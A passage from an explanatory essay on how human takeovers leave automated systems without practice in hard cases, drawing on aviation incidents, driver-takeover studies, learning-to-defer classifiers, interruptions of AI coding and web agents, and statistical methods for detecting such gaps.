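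More flying would not remove these limits, because an autopilot's rules don't change with experience. It will handle more situations only if engineers write new rules and regulators approve them. A learned driving system, by contrast, might improve at roadworks just from driving through them, if drivers let it.

In practice, the two kinds of limit have much the same result. The automatic system's record stops when the human takes over, so years of safe flight reveal little about how it would perform beyond that point. The human suddenly has to handle the hard cases. The University of Malta's *Smart Artificial Pilot*, a description of a research project, notes that switching off the automation in an emergency gives the crew extra work.

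### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how automation changes the human operator's job, using examples mainly from process industries such as chemical plants. Designers automated what they could and left the operator with whatever they "cannot think how to automate". The operator mostly watched, and had to take control when something went wrong.

Monitoring an automated process is poor preparation for taking it over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Yet handling a fault takes more skill than usual, because the process is already behaving abnormally and may need unusual actions.

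The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior. An operator who must act within seconds has very little information to act on. Operators can't make up for this by watching closely, because after about half an hour people can no longer keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens.

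In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so training also has to teach general problem-solving. She called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

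Human and machine can also both lack practice in situations that are rare or that early takeovers usually prevent. At roadworks, by contrast, the driver takes over and gets the practice that the car misses.

The dangerous state in the earlier worked example, with the car on the wrong side of the cones, came up about 25 times in a million trips. A driver who makes 500 trips a year would face it roughly once in 80 years. The software would be in control in only one of the 25 cases, but it could learn from recordings of the other 24, whereas each driver can learn only from their own experience.

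### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later, it was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots at the controls.

The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. Each probe feeds a separate computer, and the autopilot needs valid data from at least two of them. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the measured speeds stopped agreeing. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which controls engine power.

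The aircraft's computers normally follow "normal law", which keeps the aircraft within safe limits of pitch, bank and speed and stops it from meeting the air at too steep an angle. When the computers no longer had reliable airspeed readings, they also switched to "alternate law", which still has a stall warning but doesn't prevent a stall. The copilots therefore lost the autopilot and their stall protection at almost the same moment.

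The BEA reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders:

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot flying takes control and raises the nose. The speed shown on the left display drops from about 275 knots to 60. |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot announces that they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 seconds | The left display shows a valid speed again, 223 knots. The aircraft is climbing. |
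| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot flying selects full power and raises the nose. |
| About 1 minute | All three displayed speeds agree again, at 185 knots. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning soon stops. |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The copilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
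| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end. |

Everyone on board Air France 447 died. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) lists inconsistent airspeed readings and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes.

The crew's training records offer some support for Bainbridge's argument. In the previous six months, the copilot who was flying had logged 368 hours but only 16 landings. Airline pilots do most of their hand flying around take-off and landing, so he had probably done little at cruising altitude, where the air is thin and the margin above stalling speed is narrower. Both copilots' records list simulator practice in alternate law as part of their training on another Airbus, the A320, on which one had qualified in 1998 and the other in 2004.

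AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a news summary, reports that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed. The claim about unreliable airspeed seems too strong, because the BEA's records list a simulator exercise on it for each copilot in the 2008–2009 training season, though apparently not at the altitude where the fault happened on Flight 447.

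Bainbridge's point about lacking recent information fits less well. The copilots had discussed the weather ahead, warned the cabin crew about turbulence, and reduced speed a couple of minutes before the autopilot disconnected.

The situation was also hard in ways that more practice might not have overcome. The stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall, because the measured speeds had become invalid. When the copilot then correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning came back, as if he had made a mistake.

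The autopilot could not have flown on as designed, because it had no reliable speed to work with. But the inertial units, which measure the aircraft's attitude, don't depend on the Pitot probes, so engineers could in principle have written a fallback that held the attitude and engine power steady until the speed readings agreed again. According to the BEA, that usually takes a minute or two. The engineers would have had to show that holding steady was safer than handing over, which would have required studying how machines and crews each behave in such a failure.

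### How long drivers need

Road researchers study a similar handover, in which a car asks its driver to take control. Most use simulators, where they can choose when the request comes and what the driver is doing at the time. Wang and Zhou summarise this work. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found that takeover time (how long a driver takes to respond to the request) depended on how urgent the situation was, the time available, the form of the request and whether the driver was busy with something else.

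In a 2017 paper, Eriksson and Stanton reported takeover times between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a car covers 57 metres in the shorter time and 771 metres in the longer. They argued that researchers should report the whole range, because a few drivers take far longer than the rest. A car that allows enough time for the average driver will hand over too late for many drivers.

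A quick response isn't necessarily safe, because drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they have understood the traffic. Later studies therefore also measured how hard drivers braked and how close they came to other vehicles. In a 2019 review, McDonald and colleagues concluded that drivers respond to takeovers much as they respond to emergencies in manual driving.

Wang and Zhou analysed recordings of ordinary driving, where the takeovers were unscripted. They removed cases where the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206 takeovers. In 65.6% of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they began doing so before the system switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The driver's action probably caused many of these disengagements.

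In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Where the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead at that moment, Wang and Zhou estimate that the conflict lasted a median of 2.1 seconds, and more than five seconds in about a quarter of cases. Much of the data came from volunteers who had fitted their cars with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software, and who may be more attentive than most drivers.

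The recordings also contain some evidence of what the system was doing wrong. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to the drivers' behaviour after takeovers, then used it to predict how a human would have handled the approach. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing the gap faster than the model predicted. Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, of which 323 involved a rapid approach to a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those 323, the vehicle ahead was visible on video, but the car's recorded signals didn't include it, included it late or didn't match the video. The recordings can't show whether the car would have braked in time by itself.

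Sometimes the human doesn't act until it is too late. In June 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. The fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed about twice as long to take over, although those drivers were not facing an emergency.

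A driver can switch the system off by braking just before a crash, so the timing alone doesn't confirm some people's suspicion that the system switches off to avoid blame. Switching off also wouldn't keep the crash out of NHTSA's data, because the regulator's reporting order covers driver-assistance systems that were in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. But counting only the crashes where the system was on at impact would miss many of its failures.

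An earlier warning would help in some of these cases. The machine could also keep helping after it hands over. Wang and Zhou suggest that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing the danger while the driver's braking builds up, and add braking if the driver's is too weak.

### Preventing fighter jets from hitting the ground

The US Air Force built a system that acts when the pilot fails to. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. DefenceTalk reports that the Air Force lost 34 F-16s this way between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

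The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system saved a trainee who had lost consciousness in an F-16.

*Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flights into terrain and says the system can prevent 98% of these. The count of saves can't confirm the 98% figure because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

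Auto GCAS works in a situation where pilots had always been in control, and it did not need years of practice there first. The task is narrow because the ground doesn't move, engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and the same manoeuvre works almost everywhere. Developers could also test the system by deliberately flying at the ground with it set to treat the terrain as higher than it was. For a car among cones and road workers, no single manoeuvre is nearly always right.

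The system also waits until the last moment. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, lists as a design requirement that it activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would have good reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Acting late also carries little risk, since a pilot about to hit the ground can hardly be worse off if the aircraft pulls up.

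Despite these advantages, Auto GCAS took decades to develop and spread. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), the Air Force's research laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it jointly, and it should eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s. The US Navy is only now about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

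### Landing without a pilot

Garmin's Autoland is designed to land a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the first use of Garmin's Emergency Autoland in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. Autoland then flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely.

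Both pilots were conscious and could have taken over, but they chose not to because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they didn't know why the pressure had failed. The operator also described the system as all-or-nothing, so the pilots could not keep part of its help and fly the rest themselves. They monitored it and stayed ready to take control if it malfunctioned. They left the system in control because the conditions were difficult, whereas drivers habitually take over at roadworks, which leaves cars without practice there.

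Autoland incorrectly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, apparently because it could not distinguish an incapacitated crew from one that had decided to leave it in control. The tower treated the aircraft as unable to communicate, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic back.

This remains the only recorded real-world activation, although Autoland was certified in May 2020 and more than 2,500 aircraft now carry it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success is weak evidence, since a system that failed in half of all emergencies would still have a 50% chance of succeeding in its first. Deliberate tests can provide better evidence. The emergency is rare, but the landing that follows is fairly ordinary, so test pilots can rehearse it in good weather with their hands near the controls. Air traffic controllers also make the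 task easier by clearing the way, whereas nobody does this for a self-driving car stuck among traffic cones.

### An autopilot that learned from a pilot

Auto GCAS and Autoland each deal with one kind of emergency that their designers planned for. Baomar and Bentley tried to build an autopilot that could learn a pilot's skills more generally. Their system consists of 22 small neural networks, each responsible for a task such as moving the rudder or setting the throttle. It learned by imitating an experienced captain in the X-Plane flight simulator, often from a single demonstration of a task. Earlier versions had learned from Baomar, who is not a pilot, and included networks for emergencies such as engine failure.

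They tested landings in a 50-knot crosswind with gusts of up to 70 knots and strong turbulence. The simulated airliner's standard autopilot disengaged every time. To compare the two, they changed the wind direction and reduced the turbulence until the standard autopilot stayed on. An attempt counted as successful if the aircraft stayed within 0.05 degrees of the runway's centreline.

| Test | Learned autopilot | Standard autopilot |
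|---|---|---|
| Final approach in the original crosswind | 10 of 10 | Disengaged every time |
| Final approach in the altered weather | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| After touchdown in the altered weather | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A machine can therefore make such a landing, at least in a simulator, even though the standard autopilot disengaged. Baomar and Bentley's claim that their system can handle conditions beyond the abilities of experienced pilots is harder to accept, because they compared its landings with the captain's in calm weather, and the 38-knot figure is a limit on what pilots are allowed to do. The captain rated the system's overall skill as "intermediate" and wanted it to train on more scenarios and malfunctions. The system also wobbled slightly when holding an altitude or a rate of climb.

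An autopilot that stays on in extreme weather can also fail while in control. The previous version succeeded in only four of ten approaches in the same crosswind. The new version's ten successes are encouraging, but an autopilot that fails one time in ten would still have about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

According to the magazine Aerospace America, the largest obstacle to giving AI complete control of a passenger aircraft is arguably proving that it performs well in such rare situations. Regulators would need good reason to believe that the software would decide correctly in a situation that might never have occurred before. A simulator can run many trials, but the results depend on how accurately it represents an airliner in severe turbulence, where real measurements are scarce.

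Military researchers have started to test AI in real aircraft. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes a modified F-16 that used infrared sensor data to steer itself into position to intercept another jet. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports on flight tests of other AI-capable F-16s under human supervision. If the supervising pilots routinely take control during certain difficult manoeuvres, these systems could develop the same gap in competence. The test teams can avoid this by recording each takeover and repeating the manoeuvre at a safer height, where the pilot can wait longer before stepping in.

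## Do AI agents and classifiers that pass hard cases to people have the same gap?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Some can pass a case to a human expert instead of answering, which is a handover on a single question. If the expert always answers the hard cases, the classifier's answers to them never count, and it may be very bad at them.

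### How a classifier learns to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer". Earlier methods penalised a model by a fixed amount for every case it declined to answer. Learning to defer instead penalises the model for the human's errors on those cases, so it learns to defer where the human does better. For example, a model that is poor at recognising unpigmented melanomas should still answer if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

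Let r(x) be 1 if the classifier passes case x to the human and 0 if it answers by itself. Training tries to minimise the joint loss:

loss = average of [(1 − r(x)) × (model's error on x) + r(x) × (human's error on x)]

The model's error counts only on the cases it keeps. When it defers, its own answer "becomes irrelevant", as Madras and colleagues put it.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, work out what this does to training. A neural network learns in small steps, each of which changes its weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. For a given deferral rule, that direction depends on

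average of [(1 − r(x)) × (gradient of the model's error on x)]

A deferred case contributes nothing because 1 − r(x) = 0. The factor 1 − r(x) plays the same role as 1 − h(s), the system's share of control, in the formula for own-control experience.

The method alternates between training the model and passing on the cases where the model's error most exceeds the human's, with each new round of training using only the remaining cases. A case where the model starts out slightly worse than the human can therefore drop out of training, and the model may then fall further behind on it.

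### A ten-case example

Suppose a hospital has ten X-rays, six easy and four hard, and a radiologist who gets all four hard ones right. It also has a model that is too small to learn everything. The model's developers can train it on all ten cases, or train it jointly with a rule that passes the hard ones to the radiologist.

| | Trained on all cases | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases the model gets right | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
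| Hard cases the model would get right alone | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Team score when the radiologist takes the hard cases | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Model's score without the radiologist | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The joint loss is lower for the second model, because its team makes no mistakes. The loss would be the same if that model got all four hard cases right, so training doesn't correct its answers on them.

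Which model is better depends on how often the radiologist is missing. If the model has to answer a share p of the hard cases itself, the first team gets 9 − p cases right on average and the second gets 10 − 4p, so the second does better only when p is below one third. Joint training is the better choice for a hospital whose radiologist is nearly always there, but a bad one for a hospital that plans to do without the radiologist because of the team's perfect score.

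The model trained on everything gets 75% of the hard cases right and 83% of the easy ones, so difficulty explains little of the second model's failure in this example. Researchers can make the same comparison with real classifiers by training one copy each way and testing both on the deferred cases, which is much easier than the equivalent experiment with cars.

### Why anyone would train a classifier this way

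A model with limited capacity can be more useful to the expert it works with by specialising. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe a model that can only separate categories with a straight line and is given two groups of cases. The expert handles the larger group perfectly. A line fitted to both groups fits neither well, so the model should fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

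Their training loss includes a weight, α, on learning the right answer to cases that the expert gets right. They tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 in 200 artificial problems of this kind. The team did best with α at 0, when the classifier was taught nothing about the cases that the expert got right. It was then 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than with a standard method, which trains the classifier without regard to the expert and then lets whichever is more confident decide. With the higher weights, the team only matched that method.

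They also tested the approach on small photographs, using crowdworkers' labels to simulate a human expert. The classifier kept 52% of the images and got 99.2% of those right, and the classifier and simulated expert together scored 96.3%. With the standard method, the classifier kept 79% of the images and got 96.1% of those right, and the two together scored 95.1%.

These figures imply that the simulated expert got about 93% of the deferred images right, compared with 95.2% of all images, so the deferred images were somewhat harder for people too. They don't include how accurate the classifier would have been on the 48% it deferred. A hospital would need that number before letting such a classifier work alone.

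The gap can be avoided even with joint training. Mozannar and Sontag prove that with α set to 1, unlimited data and a flexible enough model, their loss produces the best possible classifier on every case, including those it defers. The gap comes from limited data and limited models. Similarly, a driving system's copying errors stop compounding when it can reproduce the expert exactly.

### When the classifier gets worse at everything

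Joint training can also cause underfitting, where the classifier fails to learn patterns in its training data. This affects the cases it keeps as well as those it defers, so it is a broader problem than a lack of practice on hard cases. Narasimhan and colleagues identified it in 2022 in systems that penalize consulting the expert, and proposed a correction that developers apply after training. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty adds a term to the loss that blurs the difference between right and wrong labels.

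Liu and colleagues found that underfitting also occurs without a fee if there are several experts. In the standard joint loss, labels and experts compete for shares of one total. If label y has a true probability of η(y), and A is the sum of the experts' accuracies on the case, the model is trained towards

target for label y = η(y) / (1 + A)

Suppose the right label has a probability of 0.8 and the next most likely label has 0.2, a difference of 0.6. With one expert who is 90% accurate, the difference shrinks to 0.6 / 1.9, or about 0.32. With ten such experts, it shrinks to 0.6 / 10, or 0.06, which is so small that a model learning from limited data can easily confuse the two labels.

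One test on the ImageNet collection of photographs added simulated experts who each knew five different breeds of dog particularly well. Although every new expert brought new knowledge, the classifier got worse, and eventually so did the team of classifier and experts. The proposed remedy rewards only one correct expert per case, the one the model already rates highest.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that this remedy lowers the scores of the other experts who were right, so a rare specialist may never get any cases. They separate the part of the model that predicts labels from the parts that predict whether each expert will be right, so that the label part learns from every case, whoever would have answered it. In their tests, the classifiers of some joint methods collapsed while the experts kept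 the team's accuracy up, and with 20 experts one method deferred at least 99% of cases. Their own method kept its classifier at about 89% accuracy.

### Training the classifier first

A simpler remedy is to train the classifier on all the cases with an ordinary loss, then freeze it and train the deferral rule. Because the classifier no longer changes, learning to defer can't make it worse. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) develops loss functions for the second stage, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers both this two-stage approach and joint training.

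The drawback is that the classifier can't specialise. Okati and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, the best model for working alone differs from the best model for working with a human. In the ten-case example, the hospital would get one fewer correct diagnosis in ten if it chose a model that can work without the radiologist.

Madras and colleagues had suggested a partial remedy in 2017. They proposed stopping the deferral decision from influencing how the model learns to predict, so that it still predicts well by itself. But a case that the model always defers still has no weight in their joint loss.

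These remedies work because classifiers have two advantages over cars. First, the training data contain the right answer for a deferred X-ray, so the classifier can learn from it even if a human would have handled that case. Second, a wrong answer about one X-ray doesn't change the next, so the classifier's mistakes don't lead it into situations it would never otherwise see. The first advantage can disappear after deployment if the hospital finds out the right answer for only some decisions.

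The theory usually treats the expert's abilities as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) drops that assumption, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method on experts whose skill and availability both change. A rule that adapts can stop sending cases to a tired or absent expert. But if nobody else is available, the classifier has to handle those cases, and joint training may have left it without the skill to do so.

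### When people interrupt coding agents

AI agents are language models that can act, for instance by running commands or clicking through websites. People interrupt them fairly often, but seldom to do the work themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does before it next stops). More experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

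Experienced users let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

In 32% of interruptions, the most common kind, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 7% came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the software, and another 7% from users who had enough help to carry on alone. Claude sorted the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

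If the 7% applies equally to experienced users, they take the next step themselves in about one turn in 160. Like miles per disengagement, this average would hide a gap if users did nearly all their deployments by hand. It would help to know the share of deployments that people do themselves, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

Deployment doesn't seem to be generally off limits to AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that operating software, which includes deploying it, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

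People made about 70% of the planning decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This may leave agents with less experience of planning real projects, but many planning decisions depend on what the user wants, which an agent couldn't learn from practice.

People also don't always keep the hardest work for themselves. When other companies built agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. In Claude Code, however, users interrupted more as tasks became more complex.

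In software, people make many of their corrections after the agent has acted. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users objected to or corrected the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version. A programmer can let an agent write bad code and then delete it, whereas a driver can't undo a car hitting the cones. The agent's mistake and what followed are therefore on record.

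Users are more cautious when mistakes could do more harm. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code. The findings suggest that developers want agents to pause where they have seen agents make mistakes. The driver in the opening example started taking the wheel at roadworks for the same reason.

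### Websites, logins and payments

The habit is easier to see on websites. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 tasks with a web agent, such as finding a flight within a budget. On the ten tasks that everyone did, people carried out 1.6 of the 8.7 steps on average. They stepped in to correct mistakes, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to get past drop-down menus and captchas (puzzles meant to keep programs out). Some stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors.

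Users differed in what they did after taking over. One group seldom intervened, and when they did, they usually stepped in late and finished the task themselves. If most users behaved like this, the agent would get plenty of practice at searching for flights but very little at the last steps of booking one. Another group made brief corrections early and handed control back, so the agent had to continue the task.

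Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict when a user would intervene, and built agents that asked the user at those moments. Users rated these agents 36.8% more useful. But if users intervened because of outdated fears, an agent that asks for help wherever they used to take over would keep asking about steps it could already handle. Waymo's cars did this with some of their requests for confirmation.

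Designers also reserve some steps for people on principle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents always get approval before irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases. It also recommends closer checks on actions an agent has not taken before in the same context. This is sensible, but it means people are most likely to stop the actions the agent has practised least.

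An agent loses less practice when the user approves its action than when the user takes over. An approved purchase goes ahead as the agent chose, and its consequences follow, but if the user types in the card number and completes the order, the agent learns nothing about what can go wrong at the checkout. Claude Code asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that people stop paying close attention when they click "approve" too often. The record then shows human oversight of actions that the agent in effect took alone.

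It can be right to stop an agent from doing a step even if it would do that step perfectly. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes an OpenAI product that can use websites requiring a login without revealing the user's password to the model. The model doesn't need to be good at typing passwords, but it may still need to handle problems related to the login, such as a session that expires halfway through an order.

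AI customer-service agents can have a similar problem when they escalate difficult conversations to staff. Suppose an agent answers questions about deliveries and passes every disputed refund to a person. Its satisfaction scores don't measure how it would handle an angry customer with a valid claim. As with recordings of early takeovers, the agent could learn from the staff's conversations how people settle disputes, but not how to recover from its own mistakes.

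### Do these takeovers affect what agents learn?

A takeover deprives an agent of practice only if the agent would otherwise have learned from that situation. Agents do much of their training in simulated tasks, where no human takes over even when the task goes badly. For example, an agent can deploy software to a copy of a server thousands of times. If users deploy to the real servers by hand, the developer lacks only evidence of how the agent does on real systems. The same is true of a car trained on simulated roadworks.

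The gap may instead appear in situations that simulations leave out. A simulated shop may have no fraud check that blocks the card, and the simulated customer may state every preference at the start. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests part of this by having users add to, revise or withdraw their requests while a web agent is working. The test measures how agents respond to new instructions, not how well they complete the steps that users prefer to do themselves.

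Takeovers matter more if developers train agents on records of real use. An agent could learn from a takeover to do what the user did, or to ask for help at that point. If developers keep only the sessions that went smoothly, the agent would learn nothing about the steps where people stepped in. The agents that Guo and colleagues built learned to ask for help. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, but doesn't state in its study of autonomy whether it trains on users' interruptions.

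Like disengagement reports, data on interruptions don't show how the agent would have done alone. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) offers a method that could help. The researchers altered websites to make tasks harder and had people attempt 140 tasks on both the original and the altered sites. People needed some extra time and actions on the altered sites, but the changes affected agents much more, and the gap in success rates between people and agents grew to 30.5 percentage points. The agents' difficulties were therefore not simply due to tasks that anyone would find hard.

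Researchers could run the same comparison on the steps that users habitually take back, such as the checkout or the final deployment. If people manage these steps easily and agents don't, the agents aren't failing because the steps are hard for everyone, but they might still lack an ability that practice wouldn't give them. Testing this would require a training experiment like the one proposed for cars, in which some copies of the agent practise those steps and others don't.

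## How can the gaps be detected?

A developer can find out where a system lacks practice before an accident happens. The easiest check is to count how often the system has handled each kind of situation alone.

### Counting unaided encounters

An encounter is unaided if the system handles it from start to finish without a takeover, a remote answer or a human approval. Miles per disengagement combines all situations, so developers need a separate count for each class of situation. The table shows such a count for a hypothetical test fleet.

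| Situation | Encounters | Share taken over | Unaided encounters | Highest plausible failure rate if none failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge | 200,000 | 1% | 198,000 | 0.0015% |
| Roadworks | 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 6% |
| Junction directed by hand | 400 | 98% | 8 | 31% |
| Dark traffic signal | 300 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The last column is a 95% upper bound. If the system fails with probability p in each encounter, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

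(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After fifty encounters without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be about 6%. The shortcut is less accurate for small numbers, so for eight encounters the table gives the exact figure of 31% instead of the shortcut's 38% (3/8).

This fleet handled 98% of all its encounters alone and never failed, but almost all of those encounters were motorway merges, so the record provides almost no evidence about the situations in the other three rows. To show that the system fails at fewer than one set of roadworks in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 unaided encounters without a failure. Because drivers take over 95% of the time, the fleet would have to pass 60,000 sets of roadworks to collect them.

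Even the 6% bound is optimistic if drivers let the car handle only the easiest roadworks. It is also valid only if the trials are independent, and fifty passes through the same cones in one week are closer to a single trial. Software that fails to recognise roadworks will also leave them out of the count, so the number of encounters should come from another source, such as the road authority's list of lane closures.

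### Estimating performance from recordings

Importance weighting tries to estimate how a system would do alone from recordings in which humans made many of the decisions. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the system would choose more often than the recordings show, and less weight to the others. With π for the system's policy and b for the executed policy, as before, the estimate over n recorded decisions is

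estimate = (1/n) × sum of [π(a|s) / b(a|s)] × outcome

Suppose the outcome is 1 for a dangerous mistake and 0 otherwise. In 100 recorded passes through roadworks, the car held its speed 10 times, with three mistakes, and slowed down 90 times, with one mistake. Alone, the system would hold its speed 80% of the time. Each recording of holding speed then counts 0.8/0.1 = 8 times, and each recording of slowing down counts 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 times:

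(3 × 8 + 1 × 0.22) / 100 ≈ 24%

That figure is imprecise because nearly all of it comes from three mistakes, but it is right on average. If the drivers had always slowed down, with one mistake in 100 passes, each recording would count 0.2 times and the estimate would fall to 0.2%. There would be no recordings of the car holding its speed, so the formula would count that choice as never leading to a mistake.

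*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the error in such an estimate equals the expected outcome of the actions that nobody took. Collecting more recordings of the same kind doesn't reduce it. The weights still reveal the gap, because they should average about 1. In the second case they average 0.2, so the recordings cover only a fifth of what the system would do.

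Driving also involves many decisions in a row, and their weights multiply. If the system is twice as likely as the recorded driver to choose each of ten successive actions, that recording gets a weight of 1,024. The method therefore suits single decisions, such as whether to enter a junction, much better than whole manoeuvres.

The same difficulty arises wherever a human decision determines which outcomes people can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) names it and uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so nobody can check whether an algorithm would have been right to release someone the judge kept in jail.

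Their remedy, called contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100, a strict judge releases 70, and both get similar cases. The algorithm picks the 20 it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. A car maker could similarly compare a tolerant driver, who leaves half of all roadworks to the car, with a strict driver, who leaves a tenth. That would test whether the software is better than the strict driver at picking the roadworks the car can handle, but it would not show how the car would have handled the half that even the tolerant driver took over.

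Records of human decisions don't show what would have happened in cases that the human blocked and the AI would have let through, so they give only a range for how the AI working alone compares with the humans. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a recent result by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that the width of this range is proportional to the share of such cases. D'Amour met the problem while helping a microlender evaluate software. The lender knew who had repaid its loans, but not what would have happened with applicants whom its staff had turned down and the software would have accepted.

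In the roadworks row of the table, drivers took over at 950 of 1,000 encounters. Without further assumptions, the rate at which the system would have failed if left alone could be anything from 0% to 95%. To narrow this range, a developer might assume that roadworks with similar recorded features are equally difficult. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that this kind of assumption fails if the human's decision depended on something missing from the data. For example, a driver may take the wheel because a road worker looks about to step out, which the data don't record.

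### Replaying takeovers in simulation

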